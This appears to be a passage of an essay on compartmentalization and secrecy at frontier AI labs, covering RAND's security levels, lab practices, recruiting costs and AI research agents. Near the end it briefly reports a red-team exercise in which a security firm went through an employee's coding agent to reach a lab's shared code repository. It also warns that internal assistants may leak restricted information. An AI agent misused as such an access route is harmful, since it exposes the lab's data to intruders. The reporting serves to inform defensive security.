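| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | She reads the whole recipe in the other team's files | A second login step, and company software that watches for intruders |
| 2 | A professional with up to $10,000 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Security training, and a formal procedure when she leaves |
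| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Someone with access writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the company logs the transfer | No personal devices or removable drives, a codename and a confidentiality agreement for each restricted area, and software that looks for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | An ordinary operation by a leading state agency, with up to $10 million | Two people have to approve the summary, and her copy carries a mark that identifies her | Searches on the way out, checks on what she publishes, rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and remote work only from approved places |
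| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so an office passes on her question and two people deliver the answer by hand | No remote work on secret techniques, strict limits on travel, and perhaps a home on the site |

According to the RAND team, the measures at the first two levels cost little, and many labs probably have them already. Level 3 is a noticeable burden, but defence contractors and companies in other regulated industries already work in much the same way. The team describes levels 4 and 5 as "a fundamentally different mode of operation". A lab might need the government's help to reach them, and some of the buildings and staff checks would take years to prepare.

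The exchange of ideas begins to suffer significantly at level 2, though, when Chen receives a summary instead of the recipe. The summary covers what she asked about, but she might have noticed something in the full recipe about the data that she hadn't thought to ask about and that the other team considered trivial. Visitors in Collins's laser study often missed a crucial detail in the same way, and compartmentalization can cause this between two teams in one building.

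### What the labs have done

OpenAI's best-known measure is "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project may see its code and data or discuss it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarizes a Financial Times report, says the company used tenting for its o1 model. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, vetted staff more thoroughly, disconnected some systems from outside networks and required approval before others could connect to the internet. OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

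More recent accounts suggest that these internal barriers covered only part of the company. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared one contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI guarded a few projects closely and left the rest open internally.

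In August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. On 2 November, OpenAI announced another round of tests in which outside researchers will use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that compartmentalization was the best way to protect techniques. If everyone at a company of 1,000 people knew every secret, he said, it would certainly have both a leaker and a spy. But *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he also discussed his own thinking openly with staff on Slack, trusting them to keep it confidential, and continued to do so as the company grew. A lab can do both if it shares its plans widely but limits who knows its techniques.

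In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Such limits protect an enormous file well but do nothing for a technique that fits on one page. Anthropic's best-known losses of 2026 were accidents. In late March it left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public, and days later it included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine update (Shazhaev, 2026, *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week*).

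Google has restricted publication of its AI research. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, told staff that the company would publish papers only after it had turned the work into products, the Washington Post reported. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers needed more approvals to publish. DeepMind said its policies still let its teams publish and contribute to the field. The best open-weight model is currently about three months behind the leading closed models on public tests, so other labs may find another way to the same result before a delayed paper appears.

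No lab is known to have imposed anything like level 5 on its whole research staff. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition is the reason. According to AsiaOne, he wrote that AI leaders care more about moving fast than about being secure, even from hostile states.

### Fewer combinations and more repeated work

A lab that divides its secrets among teams also makes it harder for anyone to combine them. Suppose a lab has 12 unpublished techniques. If everyone knows all of them, researchers can consider 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If each of four teams knows only three techniques, each can consider three pairs, so the teams can consider 12 in total. Somebody who leaves can then reveal only a quarter of the techniques, but no team can consider the other 54 pairs.

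Most of those combinations would be useless, but the lab can't tell in advance which ones. A few senior people who know all the lab's secrets could look for promising pairs, but they have less time for experiments than their staff, and each of them could still reveal every secret.

Teams that can't see each other's records also duplicate experiments. Suppose the four teams each test ten ideas a month, three that every team tests and seven that no other team does. The lab runs 40 tests but tries only 3 + 4 × 7 = 31 different ideas, so nearly a quarter of the tests are repeats. Some repeats help catch errors, but few labs would choose to run so many.

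Tenting at OpenAI made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, according to SiliconANGLE. One person said that at first "you either had everything or nothing", although more people later got access to just the parts they needed. Nobody has published a measurement of the delay.

### What researchers will pay to publish

Secrecy can also make a job less attractive. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern surveyed postdoctoral biologists about all their job offers and compared the offers made to the same person. Employers that let their scientists publish offered roughly 20% to 25% less pay.

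Stern had to compare offers to the same person because the best candidates tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose a strong biologist can choose between $100,000 at a secretive company and $80,000 at one that allows publication, while a weaker biologist has only a $60,000 offer from a secretive company. The strong biologist would have to take a 20% pay cut to publish, but comparing averages would hide this because the average offer from both kinds of employer is $80,000. In Stern's data, too, the difference appeared only when he compared each person's own offers.

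His sample was small, and biologists may care more about publishing than engineers do. For *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering who were about to look for work. The great majority preferred a job where they could publish, but the extra pay they wanted for giving this up varied widely. No one seems to have surveyed AI researchers on this question recently.

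If Stern's figure did apply to a junior researcher who earns $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic, between $70,000 and $87,500 of that would be compensation for keeping their work secret. The labs can afford this. They also have more computing power than any university, and outsiders can learn what they have discovered by joining. Secrecy hurts a frontier lab's recruiting less when its main competitors are secretive too, because candidates who want to work at the frontier have no open lab to join instead.

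A lab that is behind its rivals can attract researchers by being more open. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that technical people find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that openness makes a company more attractive to them. DeepSeek then hired and kept a strong team at much lower salaries than American labs pay, although many of its researchers might not have moved to America anyway.

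Publications also help researchers find their next job. Researchers whose best work is secret can't show it to a new employer and have to rely on the word of former colleagues. Secrecy may benefit their current lab, since competitors can't easily see whom to hire away. It harms young researchers most. Noam Shazeer can work at almost any lab partly because the 2017 transformer paper, which he co-wrote, is so well known in the field. Someone who makes a comparable discovery at a frontier lab today may never be able to claim it in public.

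Apple's experience suggests that secrecy can hurt recruiting enough to outweigh its benefits. For years Apple let its AI researchers publish almost nothing, and it had a reputation for struggling to recruit academics. In October 2016 it hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, to direct its AI research. He announced at NeurIPS that December that Apple would start to publish. Its first paper appeared within weeks and won a best-paper award at a leading computer vision conference the following summer.

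Nobody knows how many people Apple gained by publishing, because it was also spending more on AI in those years. Publishing was not enough to make Apple a frontier lab or to keep Ruoming Pang, the head of its foundation models team, who left for Meta in July 2025.

### Who is put off by security rules

Security rules can also exclude people by nationality. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit the most sensitive techniques to people with a security clearance from one country, such as the United States, and would not routinely share them with foreign staff. A large share of the top AI researchers at American institutions studied at Chinese universities. Some have since become American citizens, but a lab that applied such a rule to all its research would lose many of the people it most wants.

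Less drastic measures, such as stricter vetting, can also discourage people. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other companies were vetting staff and recruits more thoroughly because of concerns about Chinese espionage. A Chinese candidate may reasonably expect more suspicion than an equally qualified Canadian.

A company's public statements can also put researchers off. In autumn 2025 the physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind. (He shares a name with the former OpenAI researcher who now works at Tencent.) He wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China accounted for about 40% of his decision. He objected to the company's politics, not its security rules, and he went to another American-owned lab. If researchers who leave over such statements usually join other American-owned labs, the company loses more than the United States does.

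### The case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted in 2024 that American labs would soon leak key breakthroughs to China, thinks secrecy is worth these drawbacks. He estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them closely. He points to trading firms, which keep their methods secret even though an employee could ruin some of these firms in an hour's conversation. But trading firms can usually make departing employees wait before joining a competitor, which labs in California can't do.

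Aschenbrenner accepts that security might slow a lab by 10%, but he thinks an American lead that grows more slowly is better than one that China can steal at once.

Whether secrecy is worth slowing a lab down depends on how its competitors make progress. If secrecy slows the lab by 10%, the lab makes 10.8 months of progress in a year, so it loses 1.2 months each year to a competitor that does all its own research at the lab's old speed. A competitor that learns everything from the lab can't go faster than the lab, so the slowdown doesn't help it. If secrecy also makes that competitor wait six months for a technique instead of four, the lab gains two months. Real competitors do some of their own research and learn some things from the lab, so the lab gets part of that gain once but may lose time every year.

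The yearly loss also makes a lab unlikely to lock down alone, since its American competitors would overtake it. Aschenbrenner proposes that all the American labs accept the same restrictions. This would remove the disadvantage between them, but they would still lose ground to a Chinese lab that does much of its own research.

He also argues for secrecy on safety grounds, writing that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful systems safe, but a lead of one or two months would not. Open-weight models currently lag by three to ten months, depending on the test, so secrecy would first have to create most of the lead he wants to protect.

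Secrecy can also slow safety work. Outsiders can't check or improve a method they have never seen, and Buck Shlegeris says the most useful information he lacks is how labs train models to behave well. It is hard for a lab to publish only its safety research, because that research is hard to separate from the rest of its work. Training on human feedback, for example, came largely out of research on making AI follow people's wishes, and became one of the most valuable commercial techniques of its time.

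Rules that protect techniques can also keep a lab's safety problems from the public. In autumn 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three worked on safety and had accused the company of putting its own interests first, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether such a dismissal protects a secret or prevents criticism.

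OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says he had asked three outside researchers to comment on a safety document after removing the sensitive parts.

From level 2 onwards, the RAND framework addresses part of this problem by including a way for staff to report wrongdoing and protection for those who do. This works best if whoever receives the reports is independent of the company's management.

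### When AI agents hold the know-how

All these rules are meant for research done by people, but AI is doing more of it. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

An agent that runs a series of experiments leaves a record of nearly everything it did, including the settings, the failed runs and often its reasons for each step. Human researchers seldom write down so much. Research by agents therefore puts into writing some of the know-how that used to exist only in people's memories.

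Using AI agents for research allows a lab to share its techniques with fewer people. Where 20 researchers once worked on a project, three might supervise the agents, and the other 17 would have nothing from it to take to their next job. Competitors also can't hire an agent away or learn techniques from it in casual conversation. But anyone who copies the agents' logs gets the whole list of failures, while a departing researcher would remember only some of them.

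AI agents also make it easier to find what is worth stealing. The government treated only a small share of the documents Ding copied from Google as trade secrets. An agent could search all of them in minutes and pick out the few that matter. The size and complexity of OpenAI's shared repository may once have deterred intruders, according to AsiaOne, but agents can now sift through it.

An insider can use the company's own tools to search for internal information. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool for staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Those documents were not about training methods, but an employee could just as easily ask such a tool a technical question.

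A lab therefore has to decide how much each agent may read. An agent with access to everything could consider all 66 pairs of techniques in the earlier example, which would undo much of the harm that compartmentalization does to research. It would also give an intruder a single route to all 12 secrets. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how the security start-up Hacktron used a flaw in OpenAI's public forum and an employee's coding agent to reach the company's shared repository in less than 72 hours. Hacktron was testing the defences and stopped without reading the code.

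Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that an internal assistant might reveal restricted information to staff who aren't supposed to have it. At level 4 they would ban coding assistants that don't run locally.

But an agent could also make compartmentalization less burdensome. It could read the secret recipe, tell Dr. Chen how the savings depend on the data, and withhold the rest. She would have her answer in seconds, without waiting for two managers, and could ask as many more questions as she liked. The lab would have to make sure she couldn't reconstruct the recipe from the answers.

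If a lab trains its next model on its own code and logs, some of the know-how may end up in the model's weights. RAND recommends controlling such training from level 2 up. Without such controls, someone who stole the weights could get both a working model and some of the knowledge needed to build a better one.

Labs may even end up selling some of their know-how through their public models. If a model learns to find faults in large training runs that only a few experienced engineers could find before, a lab that is behind can pay to use it and, if the model is good enough, no longer needs to hire one of those engineers. American labs forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones, but a developer who asks for help with a bug looks much like any other programmer.
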